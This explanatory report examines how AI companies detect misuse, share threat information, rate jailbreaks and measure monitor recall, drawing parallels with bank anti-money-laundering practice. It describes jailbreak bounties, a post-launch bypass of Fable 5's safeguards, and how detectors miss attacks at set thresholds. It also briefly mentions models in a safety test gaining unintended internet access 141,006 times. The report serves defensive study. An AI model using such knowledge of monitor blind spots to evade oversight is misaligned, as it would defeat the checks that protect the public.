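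A typology doesn't identify anyone and can stay useful for years, but each recipient has to turn it into a rule or a classifier. An indicator, such as an address, works immediately but becomes useless when the offender changes it. Names let another institution act against a particular person, who may be innocent. Raw data can reveal things that the sender missed, but sharing it exposes every customer in it.

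### From stolen letters to a bank's rule

Cheque fraud in the United States shows how long a description of a scheme can take to reach banks. Thieves steal cheques from the mail, alter or copy them, and deposit them into accounts they control. The dates below come from FinCEN's alert about this scheme and from its later analysis.

| Date | Step | Time since the surge began |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Mail theft surges, with 299,020 complaints in the next 12 months, up 161% | |
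| 2022 | Banks file over 680,000 SARs on cheque fraud, nearly twice as many as in 2021 | about 2 years |
| February 2023 | FinCEN publishes the alert, with a list of warning signs | 3 years |
| August 2023 | 841 institutions have filed 15,417 reports on the scheme since the alert | 3½ years |
| September 2024 | FinCEN publishes its analysis of those reports | 4½ years |

One of the warning signs was a customer with no history of cheque deposits who suddenly pays in cheques and moves the money out. A bank has to add its own numbers to turn this into a rule. It might flag any account that received no cheques for a year, then receives more than $5,000 in cheques within a week and has 80% of that money moved out within three days.

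FinCEN's figures don't measure how long banks took to write such rules. Some of the 15,417 reports probably began with a customer complaining about a missing cheque. A bank can also take much longer than six months. TD Bank took more than three years to apply any rule to Zelle payments.

Most of the delay came before publication. Investigators need enough cases to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, but three years is a long time when banks were already reporting the problem. Cheque fraud is also easier to detect because its victims complain. The government can move faster when it has investigated a network itself. On October 1, 2026, as the Treasury imposed sanctions on the A7 Network, FinCEN issued an alert to help banks spot payments by the network, which Iran uses to evade sanctions, according to Newsroom America.

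Publishing warning signs also teaches offenders what to avoid. Some launderers deposit $9,900 at a time, for example, because they know that US banks must report cash deposits over $10,000. But banks can describe the suspicious behaviour publicly and keep their own thresholds secret, and some signs are hard to avoid even for people who know about them. A cheque thief who knows that banks look for quick withdrawals can leave the money in the account for a month, but that gives the bank a month to freeze it. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier, because readers can use it directly. AI companies should therefore share jailbreaks privately and publish them, if at all, only after the affected companies have fixed the weakness.

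### Sharing names and payments

Banks have tried several ways of sharing more than typologies.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Members | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), United States | USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 | About 6,100 registered institutions | Running, with broader guidance since June 2026 |
| Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT), Britain | Crime and Courts Act 2013 | More than 40 financial firms, with police and regulators | Running since 2015 |
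| COSMIC, Singapore | A 2023 amendment to the law on financial services | Six large banks and the regulator | Running since April 2024 |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) | Existing law, with an amendment expected | Five banks | Founded in July 2020; wind-down announced in July 2024 |
| Article 75, European Union | The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation | Any regulated firms that form a partnership, with authorities if they wish | Applies from July 2027 |

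Section 314(b) lets registered American institutions tell each other about customers they suspect. They may not reveal whether they have filed a SAR, but they can share the facts behind one. The law protects them from civil liability through a "safe harbor".

According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), FinCEN said in June 2026 that banks may use this power to share information about fraud, and that one bank may warn another even if it has no reason to think the suspect is a customer there. The recipient can use the warning when it decides whether to open an account. This is probably the most useful kind of sharing, because the warning can reach a bank before the launderer has an account there.

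But only about 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions that file reports take part, or roughly 2%, according to Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, an article by a compliance vendor. Many of the others are small businesses with little to share, so the participants' share of all payments must be far higher. Legal doubt may also deter some institutions. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a former official of the bank regulator, warns that no court has tested the safe harbor and that the statute covers money laundering, not fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

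Britain's taskforce brings police and banks together. Investigators bring the names of people in live cases, the banks search their accounts for them, and the members write alerts about new methods for the rest of the industry. The National Crime Agency, which runs the taskforce, credits it with supporting more than 950 investigations and contributing to over 280 arrests and £86 million in seized or frozen assets. The agency can't say how many of those arrests would have happened anyway, but these figures measure outcomes, which few figures on transaction monitoring do.

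COSMIC is narrower. Its six banks share information about business customers through a platform owned by the regulator, and only when a customer's behaviour crosses set thresholds. It first covered three risks: shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments for weapons of mass destruction. Singapore passed the law governing the platform before it opened.

Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes how five Dutch banks founded TMNL while still expecting a legal amendment that would allow collective monitoring. The banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, and had already pooled a year of transactions in a pilot. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* adds that they planned to discuss new techniques, share the names of suspected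 companies and replace their five screening models with one.

Privacy was the main obstacle. The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that the proposed law would make mass surveillance by banks possible, and parliament had still not passed it when the EU agreed its own regulation. TMNL tried to adapt by using only a subset of the data, as *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (The Paypers) reported. But the banks decided its model was incompatible with the regulation, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024).

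TMNL therefore ended for legal reasons, so its closure is little evidence against the idea, supported by Project Aurora, that pooled payments reveal more laundering. According to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), the new EU rules leave more room for cooperation. Article 75 lets partners exchange information about customers, their transactions and the suspicions they have raised, but only as far as necessary. Partners must also assess the privacy risks and notify their supervisors before they start. This suits banks that want to ask each other about a suspicious customer better than it suits a company that collects everyone's payment data in case a pattern appears.

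A shared list also spreads mistakes to the institutions that use it. In 2017 Reuters apologised and paid damages to the Finsbury Park Mosque in London, which its World-Check database had listed under terrorism. Banks around the world use that database to screen customers. HSBC had closed the mosque's account in 2014, although nobody has shown that the listing was the reason.

AI companies would face this problem on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that it reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 10.6% of those that users appealed. If five other companies had copied its list, 42,000 people would have lost access to six services because of one company's errors. Most banned users never appealed. If they were wrongly banned at the same rate, the total number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason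 to appeal.

The newer banking arrangements guard against this. Under Article 75, a bank must assess another bank's information before dropping a customer because of it, and Singapore's regulator expects banks to let customers respond to the bank's concerns. AI companies could adopt the same rule and review any customer another company names before banning them. Entries should also expire, and a company that reverses a ban should have to tell everyone who received the name.

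### What the authorities tell banks in return

Banks send governments millions of reports, but GAO found that banks rarely learn which ones were useful. Congress tried to fix this in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires FinCEN to give each institution periodic summaries of which of its reports helped, but only "to the extent practicable". FinCEN must also publish information on threat patterns at least twice a year. This second duty is easier to meet because FinCEN doesn't have to follow individual reports through several agencies.

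The missing feedback makes monitors worse. Suppose a bank has two rules that each lead to 100 SARs a year, and investigators use 20 of the reports from the first rule and none from the second. Without feedback, the bank treats both rules as equally good, and a model trained on its SARs flags the activity that both rules target. The model is trained to match the bank analysts' view of what is suspicious, which may differ from what the police consider criminal.

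Britain's taskforce partly avoids this problem, because a bank that helps with a live case can ask the investigators what came of it. EU law will soon require financial intelligence units to give feedback at least once a year, though they may give it to groups of firms. An annual comment on the quality of a bank's reports is better than nothing, but the bank can't use it to work out which rule to switch off.

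Police may have good reasons not to discuss a bank's report while an investigation is under way, but they could send the bank a simple code a year later, such as "used", "not used" or "already known". The code would reveal little about the case and give the bank the label it lacks for that report. AI companies that begin reporting more threats to the police should ask for such a code from the start, since adding one to an established system has proved difficult.

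### What AI companies exchange

AI companies share what they learn most visibly through public threat reports. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, or roughly one a quarter. Anthropic publishes similar reports, partly so that other developers can recognise the same patterns of misuse on their own platforms.

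These reports contain both typologies and technical indicators. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described how a Russian espionage group attacked hotel guests through the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and published indicators for finding the group's tools. Microsoft had described the same method in July. The two companies probably saw different sides of the operation, because an AI company can watch attackers write their tools, while a security company finds those tools on victims' computers. Institutions have good reason to share beyond the AI industry, because doing so lets them combine the two views.

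Public reports are slow, however. The September report covered activity that Anthropic had disrupted since December 2025, so other developers could have waited nine months to read about the earliest cases. When a group rebuilds its malware every time a security product detects it, a published fingerprint becomes obsolete within days or even hours. Anthropic shared some of its intelligence privately with authorities and industry partners, which is the only way indicators can reach others while they are still useful.

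The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In March 2025, its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out the terms of a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Frontier Model Forum members may use the information they receive only for listed purposes related to safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names nine of these, including improving systems that detect misuse. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and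 used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

This is encouraging, but the Forum does not report how many items its members shared, how quickly they arrived or how many attacks they stopped. The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, so an influence campaign that needs no jailbreak seems to fall outside it. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and neither does the maker of Grok. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, which matters because a banned user can move to a company that doesn't know about them.

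Competition law helps to explain the narrow scope, since rivals that exchange information can end up coordinating their business. The risk is small for technical facts. A description of a jailbreak, for example, contains no information about prices, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.

Sharing information about distillation is harder to defend on these grounds because the suspected offenders are competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about Chinese companies they suspect of distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If three leading companies agreed to refuse service to the same competitor, this could look like a boycott. They can reduce the risk by sharing what they observed and each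 deciding separately how to respond.

The companies also have an unusually strong commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, because it directly takes business from them. Their fast sharing about distillation therefore doesn't show that they would share as readily about scams, which mostly harm other people.

How companies and governments should exchange information is less settled. The Forum's 2026 brief separates voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting of incidents, and warns that if voluntary sharing triggers mandatory reporting, organisations "will rationally limit what they share". This fear is plausible, since participation in section 314(b) is low even though it has a legal safe harbor. But the argument also suits companies that want fewer obligations. A law could protect a company that passes on an early warning and still require it to report a credible plan for a biological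 attack, whether it found the plan itself or heard about it from a rival.

Others have proposed broader exchanges. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a threat fusion center, an office where different agencies combine their intelligence. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Britain's taskforce suggests that membership matters less than whether investigators and companies work on the same live cases.

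### Agreeing how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives 50 jailbreaks from its rivals needs to know which to fix first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. One purpose of the scale is to give companies and governments the same terms for discussing a weakness.

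The score combines four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The company adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. It can raise this level if the formula underestimates the danger, but it cannot lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the rating is CJS-0.

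Ratings can go out of date just as classifiers do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner can find the flaw. A company should rate old jailbreaks again when better tools or open-weight models appear.

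The fourth question also bears on the worry that offenders can learn from what is published. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating, which is a good argument for telling the affected companies first.

Adding up the scores is the weakest part of the design. Suppose each question is worth up to 4 points. A jailbreak that gives attackers little help (1 point) but is broad, easy and public (12 points) scores 13. Another gives expert-level help (4 points), but it works for only one kind of attack, is difficult to use (2 points for breadth and ease together) and remains secret (0 points), so it scores 6. Many people would fix the second one first. Anthropic's rule lets a company raise the level, which helps, but the rating then depends on the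 judgement of the company whose model has the weakness.

Outside researchers already complain about how AI companies handle their reports. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes companies that listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. The researchers are in much the same position as banks that send SARs to the government. A common scale would make disputes about severity easier to settle, especially if someone other than the affected company assigned the score. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the standard scale for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). It also considers how much attackers gain, how widely a jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A scale that six companies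 share is more useful than one company's, even if the first version is crude.

### Where sharing already works

Companies have shared information about child abuse images for years, and the results are far better than for any other kind of misuse. The method has four steps:

1. A person confirms that an image shows child abuse.
2. Software turns the image into a short code called a hash. Resized or slightly altered copies get the same code or a very similar one.
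3. A clearing house such as NCMEC adds the code to a list and distributes it.
4. Each company computes the code of every uploaded image and looks for it on the list.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matches, which relied on somebody having already identified the material.

Hashes avoid the base rate problem because they so rarely match the wrong image. Suppose users upload 10 million images a day and the software wrongly matches one harmless image in a billion. The company would get a false match about once every 100 days, compared with about 10,000 false alerts a day from the monitor in the earlier example.

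Most of the objections to sharing are also weak here. The company circulates a code instead of the image, and offenders can learn very little from the code. The material is illegal no matter who has it or what they say about it, so companies don't have to agree on a policy first. American law specifies who should receive the report.

The system still depends on the human check in the first step. In 2021 a Google classifier flagged photos that a father had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. If companies added images to the shared list without a human check, one such mistake could lead every other service using the list to flag the same parent's photos. Once a person has confirmed a new image that one company's classifier found, the other companies can use its hash to detect copies.

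### Why conversations are harder to share

A hash can't reliably match requests for help with a cyberattack, because users can phrase them in thousands of ways, in any language, and spread them over several conversations. The same words can also be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, so matching text would be much weaker evidence than a matching image. Companies also define misuse differently, and a request that one treats as security research may break another's rules.

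Looser matching creates new problems. If a company shares a conversation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, like the one the stateful monitor produces, only companies that use the same software can use the numbers, and an outsider can often reconstruct much of the original text from them. Sharing the conversation itself exposes the user's private life and, in biology, may pass on the dangerous answer that the monitor was supposed to keep from spreading. Companies can't exchange probes either, because each works only with the model it was trained on.

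Jailbreaks are the easiest text to share because many contain a reusable part that has nothing to do with the user. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring system automatically separates this part from the specific request. A company could send the reusable part to its rivals, which could test whether it works on their own models.

For most other misuse, the best thing to share is probably a typology with invented examples. Constitutional Classifiers turn a written description into training data, so the recipient doesn't need the sender's conversations. Suppose one company finds scammers using its model to run fake charities. It could write down the stages of the scam, the signs that distinguish it from a real charity's work, and 50 invented conversations of each kind. Another company could generate more examples, train a classifier and test it on stored traffic within days. Sharing this way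 would also avoid the three-year wait of the cheque fraud alert, because the company that writes the typology has seen the cases itself.

Two companies can check whether they have the same person as a user by comparing scrambled versions of payment card numbers, using methods that reveal only the matches. This is less intrusive than exchanging lists of names, although a stolen card would still point to the wrong person. It makes sense in cases involving serious cyberattacks or weapons, where a second company may hold the rest of the evidence.

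Sharing can also lead every company to miss the same misuse, so an offender who finds a gap at one company could use it at the others. Suppose two companies' monitors each catch 90% of misuse, and an offender tries the same thing at both. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of offenders get past both. If the monitors were trained on the same examples and miss the same cases, 10% get past both, and neither company can warn the other because neither has caught them.

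Companies can keep most of the benefit of sharing by exchanging evidence but building their detectors separately. Each company should generate its own examples from a shared typology. It should also keep searching for misuse that no typology describes, for example by having its model assess its own conversations, as Claude does.

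## How can anyone show that a monitor still works?

A company can update its monitor, hire enough reviewers and learn from its rivals, and still not know how much misuse it misses. It can't find out by counting alerts, because the number can fall either when there is less misuse or when the monitor gets worse.

When a monitor finds no misuse of a model, it is hard to tell whether the monitor is working. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) all involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable 5, one of its most capable models, which it released in June. Fable's stricter safeguards may have succeeded in sending offenders to the older models, or the monitor may not yet detect what offenders do with a new model.

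Anthropic has already once wrongly taken a lack of warnings as a sign that nothing was wrong, in a case involving its own models' behaviour. In one safety test, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. As thezvi points out, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

### Why a random sample isn't enough

The obvious check is to have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no misuse. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

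(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a clean sample, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The AI company in the earlier example has nearly 10 million unflagged conversations a day, so the monitor could still be missing about 10,000 cases a day. Since it catches 90 a day, its recall could be less than 1%. At ten minutes per conversation, the reviewers have spent 500 hours and still can't tell whether the monitor is excellent or nearly useless.

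To show a recall of at least 90%, the company has to show that no more than 10 of those 10 million conversations, or about one in a million, are misuse. That requires reviewing about 3 million conversations without finding any misuse, which would occupy about 325 people for a year.

Even then, a monitor with a recall of exactly 90% would almost certainly fail the test, because 3 million of its unflagged conversations would contain about three missed cases. A monitor that missed only one case a day would still fail about a quarter of the time. The reviewers would make mistakes too. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when about one scan in 100 showed cancer, and these reviewers would be looking for one case in a million. A language model could read 3 million conversations quickly, but the result would then depend on that model's own recall, which the company also doesn't know.

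A small random sample is still worth reading, because the company doesn't have to guess where the misses are. If a large spam operation made up 1 in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of its conversations 95% of the time. For rarer misuse, the company has to look where misses are more likely, or find a way to measure recall without searching for misses.

### Looking just below the threshold

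Banks use below-the-line testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fell just under the alert threshold. If a rule flags cash deposits above €10,000, for example, they might examine some between €8,000 and €10,000. If many of those are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

In the earlier table of scores, the company flags every conversation that scores above 0.8. Of the ten cases of misuse it misses each day, five are among the 40,000 conversations that score between 0.7 and 0.8, and five are among the 9.95 million with lower scores. Half of the misses are therefore in 0.4% of the unflagged traffic, where one conversation in 8,000 is misuse, compared with one in 2 million in the rest.

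Below-the-line testing works if the misuse that the monitor missed scored just below its threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC* and found that this was true in some cases but not others. One detector caught 11% of one kind of attack when its threshold was set to flag 5.4% of harmless prompts, but caught all of them when it was set to flag 7.6%. The missed attacks were just below the first threshold, so a reviewer would have found them easily. A different detector, running on another model, scored the same kind of attack lower than most harmless prompts. Below-the-line testing would have found none of those attacks, and a company using that detector might have concluded that its threshold was fine.

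The company can cover this risk by also reviewing some conversations with low scores, and then weighting the results. If a conversation had a chance *π* of being in the sample, each missed case that reviewers find counts as 1/*π* cases:

estimated misses = Σ 1/*πᵢ*

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations from one day, most of them from just under the threshold.

| Score | Unflagged conversations | Reviewed | Each miss found counts as |
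|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 5 |
| Below 0.7 | 9,949,910 | 2,000 | about 5,000 |

On average they find one case in the upper band, which correctly stands for five. In the lower band they have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding anything. The typical estimate is therefore five misses instead of the actual ten, and a recall of 95% instead of 90%. If they do find a case in the lower band, the estimate jumps to about 5,000 misses and a recall below 2%. The estimates average out to the right number only over very many repetitions, far more than a company gets by sampling once a quarter. An honest report would also give the rule-of-three limit for the lower band, which is about 15,000 misses.

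A better score would help more than a bigger sample. The company can use a second detector that works differently from the first, and choose conversations that the first scored low and the second scored high. In Leong's experiment with altered prompts, another classifier gave high scores to many prompts that had evaded the first, which suggests that this method would find some of the worst misses. The company could also sample more heavily from accounts that it later banned for something else.

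### Sending known cases through the live system

Recall is much easier to measure when the company already knows which cases are misuse, so it can write its own and send them in:

1. Experts write conversations that clearly count as misuse, and the company keeps these out of the training data.
2. Testers send them from ordinary-looking accounts, through every route that customers use.
3. The company records what happens to each case, including whether the classifier flags it, whether a triage model closes the alert and what the reviewer decides.

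If the monitor catches 270 of 300 test cases, its recall on such cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from 3,000 random reviews because all 300 test cases are misuse.

Anthropic runs a simpler version of this test. It regularly sends the same prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checks that its classifiers block the same content on all three. This is a good way to notice a classifier that has stopped working on one platform. But tests on those three routes could not reveal that the classifiers were off for the company's contractors.

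The main weakness is that the test cases have to resemble real misuse. If experts write them from last year's typologies, the company measures how well it would catch last year's offenders. A single average also hides large differences between kinds of misuse. The detector that caught 11% of one kind of attack caught 57% on average over the twelve kinds that Tehabsim and colleagues tried, but the results ranged from 3% to 96%. A company could get almost any average between those two figures, even unintentionally, depending on how many cases of each kind it included. It should therefore publish a separate result for each kind of misuse.

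Test accounts also lack the history of real ones. Testing a monitor that follows users over many sessions may require weeks of ordinary activity around each test case, so this kind of test is easiest to run for single conversations and least convincing for campaigns that offenders spread over many accounts.

### Rescoring old traffic with a newer model

The company's stored traffic contains real offenders' conversations, and a newer model may detect some that the old monitor missed. The company runs the newer model over traffic from a past period, and people read the conversations that only the newer model flagged. Anthropic did this on a large scale when it looked back at its contractors' conversations.

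Suppose the monitor caught 90 real cases in one day's traffic, and the newer model flags 60 real cases in the same traffic, 54 that the monitor caught and six that it missed. The company now knows of 96 cases, so the monitor's recall was at most 90/96, or 94%. Recall could be much lower, because the newer model misses cases too, so rescoring can prove that a monitor is worse than the company thought but can't prove that it's good.

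Two models from the same company probably share some weaknesses too. It also matters how long the company keeps its data. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explained that the company requires 30 days of data retention for that model to study jailbreaks, although this hurts its relationship with customers. A better model may not arrive within 30 days.

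Anthropic has given up some of this evidence for chemical and biological weapons by de-emphasising offline monitoring, which it once thought might measure how often users discover new jailbreaks. That may be a sensible use of its staff, but a measurement can be valuable even if it leads to no immediate action. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring among its safeguards against cyber misuse.

### Learning from cases that outsiders find

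Sometimes the police, a victim, a security company or a rival discovers misuse before the AI company does. The company can then check whether its monitor had flagged the user before the report arrived. If the monitor had flagged the user in 14 of 20 such cases, its recall on those cases was 70%, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%.

This is the only method here that tests the monitor on real misuse without relying on another of the company's own detectors. But outsiders mostly notice misuse that succeeded and did visible harm, because a blocked attempt may leave nothing to notice. Outside cases therefore make a monitor that blocks in real time look worse than it is. They suit account-level monitoring better, because a monitor can flag an account for review without stopping the user, as OpenAI's did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

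A company can also look for outside evidence. Anthropic pays firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access keys on sale. As of February 2026, these searches had found no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests) for its protected models. Anthropic acknowledged that this could reflect either "a lack of jailbreaks or a failure to access the spaces" where people trade them. An absence of outside reports is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an absence of alerts.

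### Counting the cases that nobody found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 60% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, then that catch probably contains about 60% of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for detectors too. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

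*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In the rescoring example, the monitor found 90 cases. The newer model found 60, including 54 (60%) of the monitor's 90. If it also found 60% of the cases the monitor missed, the total would be 90 × 60 / 54 = 100. The monitor's recall would then be 90%, and both detectors would have missed four cases, since together they found 96 different ones.

Chance would rarely move this estimate by more than about five cases in either direction, but the estimate also assumes that a case one detector misses is no harder for the other to find. Suppose there are also 100 cases of a new kind that neither detector recognises. The counts of 90, 60 and 54 stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200 and the monitor's recall is 45%. A milder version of this error is almost certain, because all detectors find blatant requests more easily than subtle ones. This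 makes the overlap too large, so the monitor's recall is overestimated.

The formula can also give far too high a total if the detectors have few cases in common, as when one is good at fraud and the other at cyberattacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found pairs that differ this much. On one model, a simple filter for improbable text caught every example of one kind of attack that four more sophisticated detectors almost entirely missed, but it was much worse at most other kinds. A company should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of misuse, and pair detectors that use different evidence, such as a text classifier and reports from outside. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as the smallest plausible number of cases.

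### What red teams and bug bounties can show

All these methods concern current misuse, but offenders will also look for new ways past the monitor. Companies look for these weaknesses with red teams and with bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports one.

Since May 2025, more than 100 people a month have taken part in Anthropic's bounty program for testing its biological weapons safeguards. They try to get useful answers to eight harmful questions that the classifiers should block, and Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It also pays for narrower jailbreaks, on a sliding scale, so that people keep trying. The company generally runs a separate bounty before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers.

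Test results are harder to interpret when testers find no jailbreak than when they find one. If testers work for *T* hours without success, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/*T* on their hourly rate of success. After 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be one jailbreak every 333 hours. At that rate, ten equally skilled people working full time would have about a 70% chance of finding one within a week.

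Even that limit applies only to attackers like the testers. A thousand hours from beginners who each try for an afternoon are much weaker evidence than the same time from a few experts who build on what they learn. Cunningham and colleagues found that outside experts with automated tools broke a classifier design that had held up fairly well in the reward programme. The hours also measure only how hard it is to get an answer. Testers in Anthropic's bounty use accounts that the company has approved for attacking its model, so their results don't show whether the company would notice a stranger doing the same thing.

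### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The best argument against relying on a company's own programmes is that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, seems to find new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other channels. This is thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. He also doubts that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what attackers could do.

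Access probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), direct access to the classifiers' scores, and was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. Testers who can see a score change after each attempt learn much faster than those who see only a refusal.

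An ordinary attacker doesn't have this access, so a jailbreak that AISI finds in a week might take an outsider far longer. But if experts who can see the scores search for a month and find nothing, the monitor is probably strong, and their failure is better evidence of that than the same failure by people who can't see the scores.

But a good record with one model doesn't carry over to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1, a later model, out of AISI's pre-release testing. AISI can still test a model after release, but that is too late to help fix the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

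### Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

Fable 5 had unusually thorough testing. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its cyber safeguards, and by Anthropic's account none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected that someone would eventually find one.

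Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Within days, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted a bypass that Anthropic disputed, and the public record contained no confirmed universal jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Amazon researchers found another method, which got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

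The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problems. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answers that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

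The bypass after launch is consistent with the testing before it. Anthropic had reported that nobody found a *universal* jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, and Amazon's jailbreak was a narrow one. But readers could easily take that report to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards, which turned out to be false within three days.

Whether Amazon's result counts as a miss depends on what the monitor is for. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Requests to find vulnerabilities that other tools can already find fall into a low-risk category, and Anthropic blocks many of them only as a safety margin. The bypass barely affects recall if the monitor is meant to stop prohibited and high-risk requests, but the monitor failed if it is meant to block everything the classifiers normally block. Anthropic should define a miss before anyone reports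 a bypass, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the definition under which the monitor did well.

After the incident, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of attempts. This is good evidence that the company fixed the known problem, but it doesn't measure recall on anything else, because the company built the classifier to stop that technique. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

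### Scores that hide the misses

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the developer's threshold or on how rare attacks are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how they will work in practice.

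In an extreme case, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks. Suppose it scores every attack higher than 95% of harmless requests but lower than the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is 0.95. If the company can flag at most 1% of harmless requests, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in real detectors. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four small open models. A detector called MTK, running on Llama 3, had the highest average AUROC over the twelve kinds of jailbreak, at 0.962. When allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 17% of the attacks. The highest catch rate for any of the four detectors on any model was 42%.

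A badly set threshold can also make a monitor look better than it is. Developers usually set thresholds using tidy collections of harmless instructions, and real users write differently. The researchers set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold using real prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but on Llama 2 the share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 57%. The original threshold had caught more attacks partly because it flagged far too many prompts, including those of innocent users.

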